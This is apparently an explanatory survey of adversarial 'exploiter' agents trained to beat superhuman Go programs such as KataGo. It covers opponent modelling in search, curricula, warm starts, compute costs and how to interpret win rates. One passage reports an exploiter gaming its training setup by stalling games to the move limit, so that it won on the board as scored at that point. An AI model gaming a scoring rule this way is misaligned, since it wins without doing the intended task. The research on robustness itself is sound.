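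The original trap, with its 80% chance of a blunder, shows how fast this happens. Suppose that c is 1, a win for the opponent counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and an untried reply has a value of 0. The first few simulations that enter the trap follow the blunder. The search then tries the refutation, finds that it wins for the opponent, and nearly always chooses it afterward. After 50 simulations through the trap, five have followed the blunder, so the trap's average value for the exploiter is 0.1. With A-MCTS-S it would be about 0.8. After 10,000 simulations, about 80 have followed the blunder, and the average is below 0.01. With unlimited time, the search assumes perfect replies, as ordinary MCTS does.

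Hernandez and colleagues chose this design over sampling the opponent's moves directly from the model, as A-MCTS-S does. They argued that direct sampling would produce brittle responses that work only against the modelled policy, which is a particular problem when the model is imperfect. If the search can also consider better replies, the network learns from more robust moves.

A similar concern applies to Pommerman, a game in which players try to blow each other up with bombs. *Know your Enemy* (2023) points out that a search with a fixed opponent model cannot converge to an optimal strategy if the real opponent behaves differently. As a partial remedy, the paper lets the search explore alternative moves for one chosen opponent while models still control the others, but the search then has many more positions to cover.

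The argument for robustness is sound if the exploiter may meet other opponents or has a poor model. In the version of the trap where the victim blunders only 30% of the time, BRExIt's caution would lead to the correct choice. But an exploiter built for one frozen victim must often rely on a mistake a good player would not make. Almost any competent player could save KataGo's ring until late in the game. A search that increasingly assumes perfect replies would eventually find the saving move and judge the plan nearly worthless.

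Game theorists have a formal compromise called the restricted Nash response, which *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes. It assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays a best response to the exploiter. With p = 1 the exploiter trusts the model completely, and with p = 0 it prepares for a perfect opponent. In the original trap, the model predicts a value of 0.8 and a perfect opponent would reduce it to 0, so the trap is worth

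p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0.8p

The safe move is worth 0.5 in either case, so the exploiter should set the trap only if p is above 0.625. BRExIt relies less on the model as the search runs longer, so it has no such fixed balance.

### What BRExIt's experiments found

Hernandez and colleagues tested their method on Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a 6×7 grid and try to get four in a row. Their opponents came from a program trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method without search. They froze one copy after 200,000 games and another after 600,000, and also used a mixed opponent that switched at random between the two copies from game to game. They compared four versions of the exploiter:

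- ExIt did not use an opponent model.
- ExIt-OMFS trained its network to predict the opponent's moves as an extra task, but did not use the predictions in its search.
- BRExIt-OMS used these learned predictions in its search.
- BRExIt used the opponent's true move probabilities in its search.

Hernandez and colleagues trained each version ten times against each opponent, for 48 hours each time. They then estimated the probability that a training run of one version would end with a higher win rate than a run of another. They measured the win rates with the network playing without search.

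| Comparison | Probability that the first version does better |
|---|---|
| BRExIt against ExIt | over 97% |
| BRExIt-OMS against ExIt | about 90% |
| BRExIt against BRExIt-OMS | 77% |
| ExIt against ExIt-OMFS | 80% |

These figures measure how reliably one version beat another, not the margin. Using the opponent's probabilities in the search clearly helped, and learned predictions gave much of the benefit. Learning to predict the opponent without using the predictions in the search made the results worse.

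The experiment did not test the argument for robustness. None of the versions sampled the opponent's moves directly from the model, so there is no comparison with A-MCTS-S's approach. The opponents also played without search, which means BRExIt's model of them was exact. And each search had only 50 simulations, spread over many positions, so few of the opponent's turns would have received enough visits for the search to drift far from the model.

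The experiment provides some evidence about how accurate a model has to be, because Hernandez and colleagues trained the learned models either on the opponent's full move probabilities or only on the moves it played. Training on the full probabilities produced more accurate predictions, but it led to significantly better win rates in only one of nine comparisons. That comparison was for ExIt-OMFS, which doesn't use the model in its search. Each comparison used only six training runs per side, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

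In Go, Wang and colleagues likewise found that A-MCTS-S++, which models the victim more accurately, did no better than A-MCTS-S against a victim with 4,096 visits. A-MCTS-S++ averages over rotations and reflections, which corrects small errors in the policy head but not the much larger error of treating a searching victim as one that doesn't search.

BRExIt-OMS is also the closest thing to a test of A-MCTS-VM, since both learn to predict the victim from its games. Its success is encouraging, but A-MCTS-VM would have to predict the results of a deep search in Go, which is much harder than imitating a small network that plays Connect Four without search.

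### How much search does the exploiter need?

Wang and colleagues varied the cyclic-adversary's visits per move while keeping the victim's at 4,096. The adversary won most often with 128 to 600 visits. More visits did not help and may have reduced its win rate, though with about 150 games per setting, a small decline could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the exploiter's strategy doesn't benefit from looking further ahead. An incorrect model of the victim could also contribute. A longer search looks past more of the victim's replies, so it relies more on the model's predictions and less on value estimates learned from real games. Finally, the exploiter had trained with 600 visits, so its network may work best with about that much search. Repeating the test with A-MCTS-R would help separate these explanations, but at 4,096 simulated visits it would take an extremely large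 amount of computation.

Tseng and colleagues found that three of their exploiters did well against victims with 512 visits but much worse against victims that searched more. The exploiters used 600 visits, so they might have been winning simply because they searched more than the victim. To test this, the researchers kept the victims at 512 visits and reduced the exploiters' search.

One of the three exploiters, the atari-adversary, captures rings while leaving many of its own stones open to immediate capture. Against the KataGo network that had been through nine rounds of adversarial training, it won 81% of its games with 600 visits and 13% without search. Across all three exploiters, win rates without search ranged from 13% to 29%. With 64 visits, an eighth as many as the victim used, they ranged from 55% to 91%, and one exploiter did as well as it had with 600.

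The exploiters therefore did not win by searching more than their victims. Without any search they lost most of their games, but 64 visits restored much or all of the lost performance. Even the 13% is remarkable for a small network that picks its moves without looking ahead, against a victim that Tseng and colleagues estimate to be superhuman.

These tests changed the amount of search only after training, so they understate what search contributed overall. Each exploiter's policy head learned during training to imitate search results, and it kept what it had learned when search was switched off. In the bargaining game Deal or No Deal, Li and colleagues trained an exploiter without search, and it learned much more slowly than the versions that used search.

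## Which starting weights and training order let the exploiter learn?

An exploiter with random weights loses every game to a strong victim, so it learns almost nothing from the results. Researchers can train it against easier versions of the victim first, which is called a curriculum, or give it a warm start by using weights from an already trained network. The cyclic-adversary, which beats KataGo by capturing rings of stones, started from random weights and trained through a long curriculum. Later exploiters that started from its final weights usually needed less training, but they all learned versions of the same exploit.

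In this research, a warm start can use weights from:

- the victim itself, or an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy) of it
- an exploiter that has learned to beat a weaker victim
- an exploiter that beat the victim before its developers added a defence

Training can start from a copy of the victim, which plays good Go but has the victim's blind spots, or from an existing exploiter, which already has a strategy that beats at least one opponent despite playing bad Go.

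### Starting from random weights

Wang and colleagues started both of their main exploiters from random weights because their attacker has no access to the victim's weights. They also wanted the exploiters to explore for weaknesses, and thought that starting from the victim's weights might just produce a stronger Go player.

The disadvantage is a very slow start, because a game teaches little if its result is predictable. Suppose the exploiter wins with probability p, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The variance of the result is

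p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when the exploiter wins half its games, but only 0.001 when it wins one in a thousand.

KataGo's extra training targets, such as who will own each point at the end, help with this. Even a lost game on a full-size board provides an ownership label for each of the 361 points, so the exploiter can learn which stones survive before it ever wins. DeepMind's chess exploiter followed AlphaZero's method, which lacks these targets, and never got past this stage against the stronger victims.

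Some evidence from self-play also suggests that extra targets help. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared AlphaZero-style agents with exact solutions and found that an extra training target brought the agents' moves much closer to perfect play, especially in Chomp, a game about eating a chocolate bar with one poisoned square. This is only indirect support, because one side always wins in self-play, while a new exploiter may never win.

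### The 28 stages of the cyclic-adversary

The pass-adversary, which tricks KataGo into passing too early, trained on a short curriculum of six KataGo checkpoints, all without search. It moved to the next checkpoint each time its win rate exceeded 50%. The first was checkpoint 127, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Without search, this network lost every game to a program that played random legal moves, so even an untrained exploiter could win some games.

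The patch against early passing removed this easy way to win. The patched checkpoint 127 lost only to a program that mirrored its moves. That is probably why Wang and colleagues began training the cyclic-adversary against a much earlier network, checkpoint 39.

| Stages | Victim (all patched) | Victim's visits per move | Win rate needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Checkpoints 39, 49 and 63 (6 blocks of layers) | No search | 50% |
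| 4–6 | Checkpoints 79, 99 and 127 (10 to 20 blocks) | No search | 50% |
| 7–11 | Checkpoints 200, 300, 400, 469 and 505 (40 blocks) | No search | 50% |
| 12–21 | Checkpoint 505 | 2, doubling up to 1,024 | 75% |
| 22–28 | Checkpoint 505 | 1,600, then 4,096, doubling up to 131,072 | 75% |

Checkpoint 505 is the main victim in the earlier experiments. The exploiter keeps its weights from one stage to the next, so each stage starts with weights trained to exploit a weaker victim.

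The last stages use by far the most compute, because each training game takes more compute when the victim searches more. The cyclic-adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo trained on, but used 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. After 1,206 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor), it was already winning 94% of games against a victim using 4,096 visits. Another 1,017 GPU-days raised this only to 95.7%, though the extra training was also meant for victims that search more.

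In later experiments, Tseng and colleagues adjusted the thresholds to save compute. They usually moved on at a 75% win rate, but raised this to 90% once the victim used several hundred visits. When the exploiter wins 90% of its games, the variance of the outcome is only 0.09, so it learns less from each game on average. But doubling the victim's visits roughly doubles the compute per game, so it can be worth playing more games at the lower visit count first.

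The exploiter's strategy changed during training. A Go expert on Wang's team looked at sample games from about every tenth of the run, which lasted 545 million steps (KataGo counts each position the network trains on as one step). Early on, the exploiter beat checkpoint 39 without any pattern the expert could identify.

By about 220 million steps, the exploiter was consistently beating checkpoint 505 without search. It surrounded a large victim group that was short of liberties and left many of its own single stones open to capture nearby. The victim often lost the group by filling one of the group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected. Most of these groups were not rings. The method almost never worked when the victim searched with 4,096 visits.

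From about 270 million steps, the exploiter mostly used rings, the exploit that made it famous. By then it could already beat the full-size network playing without search, but it struggled against victims that searched until nearly 500 million steps, when it began to set traps that took more moves to complete. There is no run without a curriculum to compare with, so it is unclear whether an exploiter could have found rings directly.

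### What the exploiter forgets

An exploiter can lose its ability to beat earlier victims. For much of its training, the pass-adversary won more than 90% of its games against both checkpoint 127 and checkpoint 505. As it kept training against checkpoint 505, its win rate against checkpoint 127 fell to about 22%. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the later network.

They also trained a separate exploiter against each of the two checkpoints. Each exploiter did better against the checkpoint it was trained against, even though checkpoint 505 is the stronger player. An exploit that works against an early network may therefore be useless against a later one, so a curriculum has to teach new exploits as well as improve old ones.

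The cyclic-adversary also began to lose more often to checkpoint 39, but the expert doubted that this network had understood the trap. It made many defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some happened to save the group.

An exploiter does not always forget how to beat earlier victims. In the nine rounds of adversarial training by Tseng and colleagues, each new exploiter could generally still beat all the earlier versions of the victim, even though the games from one round had dropped out of its training data before the next round ended. Each victim began as a copy of the last, so a trick that worked against one was more likely to work against the others.

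### Starting from the victim's own weights

An exploiter that starts as a copy of the victim avoids the problem of never winning, because with equal search it wins about half its games against the original before any training. But it may have trouble finding the victim's mistakes because it makes the same ones. KataGo's value head rates a doomed ring of stones as safe, so a search that uses the same value head would rarely choose moves that surround one.

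Wang and colleagues tried a milder version of this idea. They started an exploiter from checkpoint 63, an early KataGo network the same size as their exploiter's network, and trained it against the patched checkpoint 505. It learned to win with a seki, a kind of position that the patched victim misplays because it can't pass.

In the paper's example of a seki, the opposing groups share two empty points, and if either player fills one, the other can fill the second and capture. Both points lie outside the patched victim's permanently safe territory, so the victim has to fill one of them once it has no other moves. The exploiter only has to create the seki and wait. This fails against the unpatched victim because it can pass.

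The starting weights may have made this exploit easier to find. In the example, the mistake changes the score by 34 points, so an exploiter that had given up most of the board would still lose. A network that already plays reasonable Go can stay close enough in score for a seki to decide the game. But this was a single run, and another run from the same weights might have found something else.

An exploiter's network could also start by training on the victim's self-play games instead of copying its weights. This would work for a network of any size, but it could pass on the victim's blind spots. When Tseng and colleagues moved from a small transformer to a larger one, they first trained the new network on the old one's games, and it quickly became vulnerable to the cyclic-adversary during this pre-training.

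Tseng and colleagues also tried starting an exploiter from the weights of checkpoint 505, the victim it was meant to beat. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million steps, by which time their other exploiters had clearly improved. They don't rule out that it would have improved later.

Old training data may have held this exploiter back. When they warm-start a network, they usually copy its old training data along with its weights, because a network that trains on only a few new games tends to overfit. KataGo's program draws on a window of the most recent positions. If N is the total number of positions so far, the size of the window is

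m = (0.4 · m₀^0.35 / 0.65) · (N^0.65 − m₀^0.65) + m₀

where m₀ is 250,000. Checkpoint 505 had trained on about 2.9 billion positions, which gives a window of about 68 million. The program uses each position about four times, so 50 million steps correspond to only 12.5 million new positions. If this run followed the usual practice, about four fifths of its window at the end still came from the victim's self-play.

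Old data is probably not the whole explanation. In the first round of adversarial training, a copy of the same victim learned to defend against the cyclic-adversary in only about 16 million steps, despite an equally large window. But countering a trick that an opponent keeps repeating is presumably easier than discovering a new one.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison between exploiters that start from the victim's weights and exploiters that start from random weights. Both would need to be the same size and train against the same victim, with the same curriculum and compute. The flat run is not such a comparison because it had no matching run from random weights.

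The closest controlled evidence comes from PSRO, a method that builds a group of agents by repeatedly training a new one to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. *Fusion-PSRO* (2024) compared starting the new agent from three kinds of random weights, from an earlier agent's weights, and from a blend of several earlier agents' weights. Both kinds of trained weights gave the new agent higher rewards at the start, and the blend also led to better approximate best responses. The agents did not play against a frozen AlphaZero-style victim, so the result supports starting from trained weights in general but doesn't show which weights would help an exploiter find the worst flaw in KataGo.

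### Starting from an earlier exploiter

After KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, Wang and colleagues continued to train the finished cyclic-adversary against the new networks. They trained it first against an earlier retrained network with 32 to 1,600 visits, then against the May 2023 network with 32 to 2,048 visits. They also tried training it directly against the May 2023 network, starting at one visit. Training against the earlier network first produced a higher win rate, but it may also have involved more training.

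Tseng and colleagues used three exploiters as starting points. Two were the finished cyclic-adversary and the version that Wang and colleagues had retrained against the May 2023 network. The third was an early checkpoint of the cyclic-adversary, saved after 227 million steps. At that stage it could beat KataGo without search but had not yet settled on attacks involving rings, and they hoped it would explore more.

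| Exploiter | Starting weights | Victim | Further training (GPU-days) | Exploit | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gift-adversary | Early checkpoint | KataGo, December 2023 | 1,697 | Gift of two stones | 91% at 512 visits |
| atari-adversary | Early checkpoint | After nine rounds of adversarial training | about 1,240 | Ring | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 |
| stall-adversary | Finished cyclic-adversary | After nine rounds of adversarial training | 211 | Ring | 91% at 512, 5% at 4,096 |
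| ViT-adversary | Finished cyclic-adversary | Vision transformer | 409 | Ring | 78% at 65,536 |
| continuous-adversary | Exploiter of May 2023 network | KataGo, December 2023 | 1,098 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 |
| big-adversary | Exploiter of May 2023 network | KataGo, May 2024 | 293 | Ring | 75% at 4,096 |

The gift-adversary found the only exploit in the table that doesn't use a ring. The victim plays a stone that lets the exploiter capture two. Normally the victim could take one stone back at once, but the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier board position. The exploiter arranges the board so that this rule blocks the recapture and one of its dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives the forbidden moves as an input, and the gift would gain the victim nothing even without the rule.

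The atari-adversary started from the same early checkpoint but ended up with an attack based on rings. (In Go, stones are in "atari" when the opponent could capture them on the next move.) The adversary gets the victim to build part of the ring from bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with a gap of one row between them. These joints are normally strong because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the player can connect the pairs by playing on the other.

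At the end, the exploiter threatens to cut one of the joints. The victim connects it, which uses up the ring's last spare liberty, and the exploiter captures the whole ring. The victim could have saved itself by capturing one of the exploiter's many exposed stones. The early checkpoint had also left many stones open to capture and got the victim to fill its own liberties, so the starting weights still influenced the exploiter's play after more than 560 million further steps.

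The atari-adversary and the stall-adversary, which begins its games by passing several times, offer the fairest comparison of starting points because they had the same victim and similar curricula. The exploiter that started from the finished cyclic-adversary reached a higher win rate at 512 visits with about a sixth of the further training. It did not use less compute overall, because its starting weights had taken 2,223 GPU-days to produce, while the other exploiter's early weights had taken only 164. At 4,096 visits, both exploiters nearly always lost.

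A finished exploiter is therefore a good starting point for checking whether a defence has removed a known weakness, especially if someone else has already trained it, but it is less suitable for finding unknown weaknesses. All four exploiters in the table that started with a ring strategy kept it, while one of the two that started from the early checkpoint found a new exploit. Two runs against different victims are too few to show how often an early start leads to a new exploit.

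The gift-adversary's new exploit was also less effective against deep search, and its win rate dropped sharply as the victim's visits increased. The continuous-adversary and big-adversary still won a substantial share of games at 65,536 visits, even though neither had trained against a victim using more than 1,024. Tseng and colleagues suggest that starting from an exploiter that already beats a strong searching victim may steer training away from fragile exploits. The stall-adversary is a counterexample, because it started from such an exploiter and still failed at high visits.

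### Runs that get stuck

An exploiter can stop winning if its curriculum gets harder too quickly. In the fourth round of adversarial training, Tseng and colleagues moved an exploiter from a partly trained victim to the finished one with 64 visits. Its win rate was 3% and did not seem to be rising. More practice against the easier victim raised it to only 5%.

Training worked better when the researchers restarted it against the finished victim with 4 visits. They think they could have skipped training against the partly trained victim and saved 420 GPU-days. The gift-adversary had trouble even when the victim's visits rose from 4 to 8, so they added stages at 5, 6 and 7.

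The exploiter can also learn a useless strategy. Partway through its training, the gift-adversary began dragging games out to the move limit with long fights. The program then scored the board as it stood, so the exploiter could win from a position it would have lost if play had continued. When Tseng and colleagues began counting these games as losses, the share of games reaching the limit fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero when they made the penalty worse than any normal loss.

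The exploiters from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against victims with 16 or more visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that these exploiters were stuck in local minima, where they kept refining the first trick that worked a little when a very different one would have worked better. The final exploiter supports this explanation because it could beat the victims from all three rounds even at high visits. But it also had much more training than the exploiters from rounds six and eight, so those two may have stopped training too early.

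A flat training curve is hard to interpret. The original cyclic-adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The atari-adversary also stopped improving, and it is impossible to tell from its curve whether more training would have led to a similar jump.

Another sensible rule is to train until the win rate levels off. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) used this rule for a digital card game, where each attacker started as a trained policy and continued training against a frozen defence. Against the agent ByteRL, the attacker's win rate peaked at 97.0% but settled at 90.1%, so using the peak would have overstated its usual performance by about seven percentage points.

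## What does an exploiter's win rate say about the victim?

An exploiter with a high win rate has either found a weakness in the victim or become a better player than the victim. Games against a third player can show which. Exploiters trained against KataGo lose to human beginners, so they must beat KataGo by exploiting specific mistakes it makes. Several other Go programs make the same mistakes. A low win rate is much less informative, because another exploiter trained against the same victim may win far more often.

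### Is the exploiter simply a better player?

If someone found a more efficient way to train Go programs and used it to beat KataGo, Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call that an attack. They look instead for non-transitivity, where the exploiter beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the exploiter. An exploiter that was simply stronger than the victim should beat the third player too.

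The cyclic-adversary, which captures rings of stones, beats KataGo in more than 95% of games at 4,096 visits per move. The evidence that KataGo beats human professionals is indirect. ELF OpenGo, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, won all 20 games against four professionals from the world's top 30. An early KataGo network was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo's final network when both used 1,600 visits, and the 2022 victim is stronger than that early network.

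A Go novice on Wang's team beat both exploiters. The novice won by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White against the cyclic-adversary, and won overwhelmingly against the pass-adversary, which tricks KataGo into passing too early. The cyclic-adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public in a month on KGS, an online Go server, and ended up at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. GNU Go, an old program that never came close to professional strength, ranks at 10 to 11 kyu on the same server (lower kyu numbers are stronger).

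These games weren't entirely fair to the exploiters, because their search predicted the humans' moves with KataGo's policy head. Nobody has tested whether an accurate model of the humans would have helped much, but Wang and colleagues doubt it, since the exploiters often do badly even against other versions of KataGo.

The result is surprising because *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) argued that games like Go become more transitive as players get better. If so, cycles should be rare at KataGo's level.

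Tseng and colleagues suggest a criterion that doesn't depend on the exploiter's strength. A hypothetical all-knowing observer can pause the victim's game at any point and ask a person of ordinary skill, who gets no hindsight, to choose the next few moves. If at some points the person would consistently and intentionally get a much better result than the program, the program is not "human-robust". Every KataGo network they attacked fails this test, because an amateur could have saved the ring by capturing the stones inside it. If KataGo had lost to a stronger player in the ordinary way, an amateur's moves would not have helped.

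Both tests are especially useful when the exploiter wins less than half its games. A copy of the victim would win 50% against the original, counting both colours, so a lower figure doesn't prove a weakness by itself. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, an exploiter with win rate p earns an average of

2p − 1

per game. The retrained cyclic-adversary won 47% of its games against KataGo's May 2023 network, for an average of −0.06. The copy would earn 0, so the 47% adds nothing as a formal lower bound on exploitability. It is still strong evidence of a flaw, because the exploiter won by capturing rings and its predecessor lost to beginners. A player like that should almost never beat KataGo.

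DeepMind's later Go results are harder to interpret. Without a curriculum, the exploiters in the 2022 version of *Approximate Exploitability* won about 20% and 40% of their games, which is also less than a copy of the victim would win. The paper's main text reports no games between these exploiters and a third player. The higher win rates with a curriculum don't show by themselves whether the exploiter found a trick or learned to play Go very well.

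### How much did the exploits cost?

Wang and colleagues also measured how much computation their exploiters used, to rule out wins that came only from training longer or searching more deeply than the victim. The cyclic-adversary used only 600 visits per move, even against a victim that used ten million. The table compares the training compute.

| | GPU-days | Share of KataGo's compute | Training games | Share of KataGo's games |
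|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-adversary | 20.4 | 0.13% | 92,000 | 0.16% |
| Cyclic-adversary | 2,223 | 14% | 1.01 million | 1.8% |
| KataGo (2022 victim) | at least 15,881 | 100% | 56.6 million | 100% |

The cyclic-adversary was beating the victim long before the end of its training. After training with 4.7% as much compute as KataGo, it won 64.6% of its games against a victim with 4,096 visits, and after 7.6% it won 94%.

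The cyclic-adversary used 14% of KataGo's training compute for under 2% as many games because its later victims searched so much. Dividing compute by games gives about 24 seconds of V100 time per game for KataGo, 19 for the pass-adversary and 190 for the cyclic-adversary. KataGo's self-play used at most about 1,500 visits per move, while the cyclic-adversary's last victim used 131,072.

The percentages depend on an uncertain estimate of KataGo's training cost. Wang and colleagues had records for an earlier part of the training, which took 6,730 GPU-days and produced 1.23 billion positions. The 2022 network had trained on 2.90 billion, so they scaled up the cost:

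6,730 × 2.90 / 1.23 ≈ 15,900 GPU-days

They consider this a lower bound because the later training used larger networks and more search. Tseng and colleagues later estimated 21,681 GPU-days, which reduces the cyclic adversary's share from 14% to about 10%.

The exploiter's budget also leaves out the compute used to train KataGo's networks. The exploiter needs the victim's network to predict replies during search, and it needs older KataGo networks as easier opponents in its curriculum. Other people had already trained all of these networks, which are public. An attacker would not have this advantage against a program with no public networks.

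An opponent trained with little compute can still win by playing better Go rather than through a trick. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo and another open-source program, Leela Zero, after 513 GPU-days of training, less than a quarter of what the cyclic-adversary used. It played better Go than they did because its training method was more efficient.

A victim also isn't necessarily sound just because its exploiter used much more compute than it did. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer-based Go program for 563 GPU-days. The exploiter that beat it had used 2,632 GPU-days in total, or 467% of the victim's compute, mostly because it started from the finished cyclic-adversary. The percentage is so high because the victim took little compute to train, and the exploiter still won 78% of the games by capturing rings.

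### Does the flaw belong to one network?

If an exploiter beats only the network it trained against, it may have found a quirk of that network's weights. To check this, Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic-adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo used 80,000. Both programs are probably superhuman at those settings.

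The cyclic-adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). With so few wins, the true rates could plausibly be about 3% to 12% and 1% to 8%, respectively. Any wins are remarkable for a player of novice strength, since the best humans almost never beat these programs. The adversary also had the wrong victim model, because its search still predicted KataGo's moves.

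These low win rates don't show that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are safer than KataGo, because nobody had trained an exploiter against them. Human players provided better evidence of how vulnerable they are. A Go expert on Wang's team studied the cyclic-adversary's games and learned to carry out the exploit without a computer's help. Like the exploiter, the expert placed a small group for the program to surround and held enough of the rest of the board that capturing the surrounding stones would win the game.

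In one game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, the expert had the inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210. The expert also beat Leela Zero with 100,000 visits and won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest program then available on KGS. The expert won another game after giving JBXKata005 nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent.

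Other players have since used the exploit against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. Golaxy and FineArt are closed-source, so an exploit discovered on an open program can work against one whose network the attacker has never queried. People could also understand the cyclic-adversary's idea and adapt it to a new opponent, which shows that the exploit is more than a fragile sequence of moves that works against one set of weights.

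The trained exploiters adapt much less well than people do. After Wang and colleagues retrained the cyclic-adversary to beat KataGo's May 2023 network, it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits but only 12.75% against a KataGo network with a different design. The gift-adversary, which gets KataGo to give away two stones, was even more specialised and did poorly against older KataGo networks. But when KataGo's developer, David Wu, gave those older networks positions from the gift-adversary's games, they misjudged the positions too, so they had the same flaw even though the gift-adversary couldn't steer them into those positions.

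An exploiter's failure against a new program is therefore weak evidence that the program lacks the flaw. Showing it positions where the exploit is already under way, or training the exploiter further against it, is more informative. Further training raised the cyclic-adversary's win rate against the transformer from 2.5% to 78%, even though the transformer was searching much more. The retrained exploiter also did very well against a small convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues had trained for comparison, so it hadn't learned a trick specific to transformers.

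The transformer and the comparison network also became vulnerable to the original cyclic-adversary early in training, and grew more vulnerable as they got stronger at ordinary Go. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the common cause is either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally.

### Why does it matter how hard an exploit is to find?

A chess or Go player is maximally exploitable if even one line of play reliably beats it, so the 2020 preprint of *Approximate Exploitability* suggests also measuring how much training an exploiter needs.

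The 2022 paper illustrates this with two Leduc poker players. The first always folds, and the second comes from the self-play algorithm CFR+, stopped after 7 passes. Their exploitabilities are almost identical, at 1 and 1.01 chips per hand.

A player who always folds loses the one-chip ante, and an exploiter can win it by always betting. The CFR+ player's actions depend on its card and the betting so far, so the exploiter has to learn different responses for different situations. The training curves show that the exploiter took longer to reach its full winnings against the CFR+ player than against the player who always folds.

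Tseng and colleagues turn this idea into a definition, which they call training-compute robustness. For a chosen level p, it is

R(p) = the least compute that can train an exploiter to win at least a share 1 − p of its games

where the exploiter may use no more compute per move than the victim. The minimum covers every possible training method, including ones that nobody has tried. In practice, researchers can therefore only find upper limits. The cyclic-adversary won 94% of its games after 1,206 GPU-days, so R(6%) for the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits is at most 1,206 GPU-days. For p = 50% there is always a simple upper limit, which is the cost of training the victim again from scratch.

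An estimate extrapolated from a single training run can badly overstate how hard a victim is to exploit. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated from the training curve against the May 2023 network that reaching a 90% win rate at 4,096 visits might take 10,000 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues later started from the same retrained exploiter and needed only 293 more GPU-days to win 75% of games against the stronger May 2024 network. The two figures involve different networks and win rates, but anyone relying on the first would probably have expected the second attack to take far more compute.

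Luck and the choice of curriculum also affect how much training an exploiter needs. One exploiter trained for 1,098 GPU-days, mainly against KataGo networks from late 2023, and won 27% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The exploiter trained for 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 network won 35% against the December network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the first exploiter's curriculum was unnecessarily long and that it happened to settle on a narrow version of the exploit that was hard to improve. They don't think the December network was harder to exploit.

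### How strong was DeepMind's Go victim?

A win rate against a superhuman player is more surprising than the same win rate against a good amateur, so the victim's strength matters. The AlphaZero agent in DeepMind's 2022 experiments never played KataGo or a human, and DeepMind has not released it, so outsiders can't test it. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength from published matches between programs, using several reference points whose strength relative to human players is roughly known. The ratings in the table use the Go Ratings website's scale, on which the world's top player had 3,845 at the time.

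| Reference point | Its strength in human terms | Resulting estimate for the victim |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | 10 to 11 kyu | 3,174, in the world's top 300 |
| Pachi with 100,000 simulations | At most 4 dan | 3,419, about the top 100 |
| Pachi with 10,000 simulations | 2 dan | 3,813, just below the top player |
| AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol | Won 4 of 5 games | Slightly stronger than Lee Sedol |

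Wang and colleagues conclude in their appendix that the victim was between the top 300 and slightly superhuman, although their main text puts the lower end at the top 200.

The estimates disagree partly because the gaps are so large. The victim is rated 2,099 points above GNU Go, so GNU Go should win about one game in 177,000. Nobody can measure such a gap directly, so it has to be added up from matches between programs of intermediate strength. Gaps measured this way may exaggerate the gaps that the same programs would show against people. The two versions of Pachi are rated 638 points apart against other programs, but the human ranks assumed for them imply a difference of only about 240.

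The comparison with Lee Sedol has a different problem, the time limit. AlphaGo and Lee had two hours each, while the calculation depends on how they would have done with one second per move. Go programs lose strength predictably with less time, but humans probably don't follow the same pattern. All four estimates also assume that strength is transitive, which the exploiters show isn't always true.

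These figures apply to the weaker of DeepMind's two victims in the 2022 paper. The other was rated 207 points higher, so it was more likely to be superhuman. The only published opponents of the Go victim in the 2020 preprint are GNU Go and Pachi. The victim's wins against them suggest it was better than a strong amateur but don't show how much better.

Matches against people avoid most of these problems. Tseng and colleagues entered their transformer in 1,000 ranked games on KGS, where it reached ninth place, and also paid professionals to play it. DeepMind's 2022 result does not include such games. It shows that self-play can leave exploitable flaws in a very strong Go player, but the KataGo experiments are much better evidence about superhuman players.

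### What can a failed run show?

DeepMind's chess exploiter never learned to beat the stronger versions of its victim. This result gives no useful lower bound on exploitability, because a copy of the victim would have done better. It is also weak evidence of how hard the victim was to exploit, since training-compute robustness depends on the best possible training method and DeepMind tried only one.

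How much a failure should change anyone's mind depends on how often the method succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose that a researcher is 95% sure a victim has a serious flaw. If the method would find such a flaw 10% of the time, then after a failed run the probability is

0.95 × 0.9 / (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05) ≈ 94%

so the researcher has learned almost nothing. If the method would find the flaw 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 66%. For the chess exploiter, the chance of success was probably low. It started from random weights, had no curriculum and lost every early game, so it would have had trouble learning even a simple exploit.

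Small changes to an exploiter's method can turn failure into success. The 2022 paper by Timbers and colleagues cites an experiment with local best response, an older poker method that looks one action ahead. Against one fixed poker policy, its results ranged from losing 867 thousandths of a big blind per hand to winning 46, depending only on which bets it could choose from. In Go, a curriculum greatly raised the exploiter's win rate against unchanged victims.

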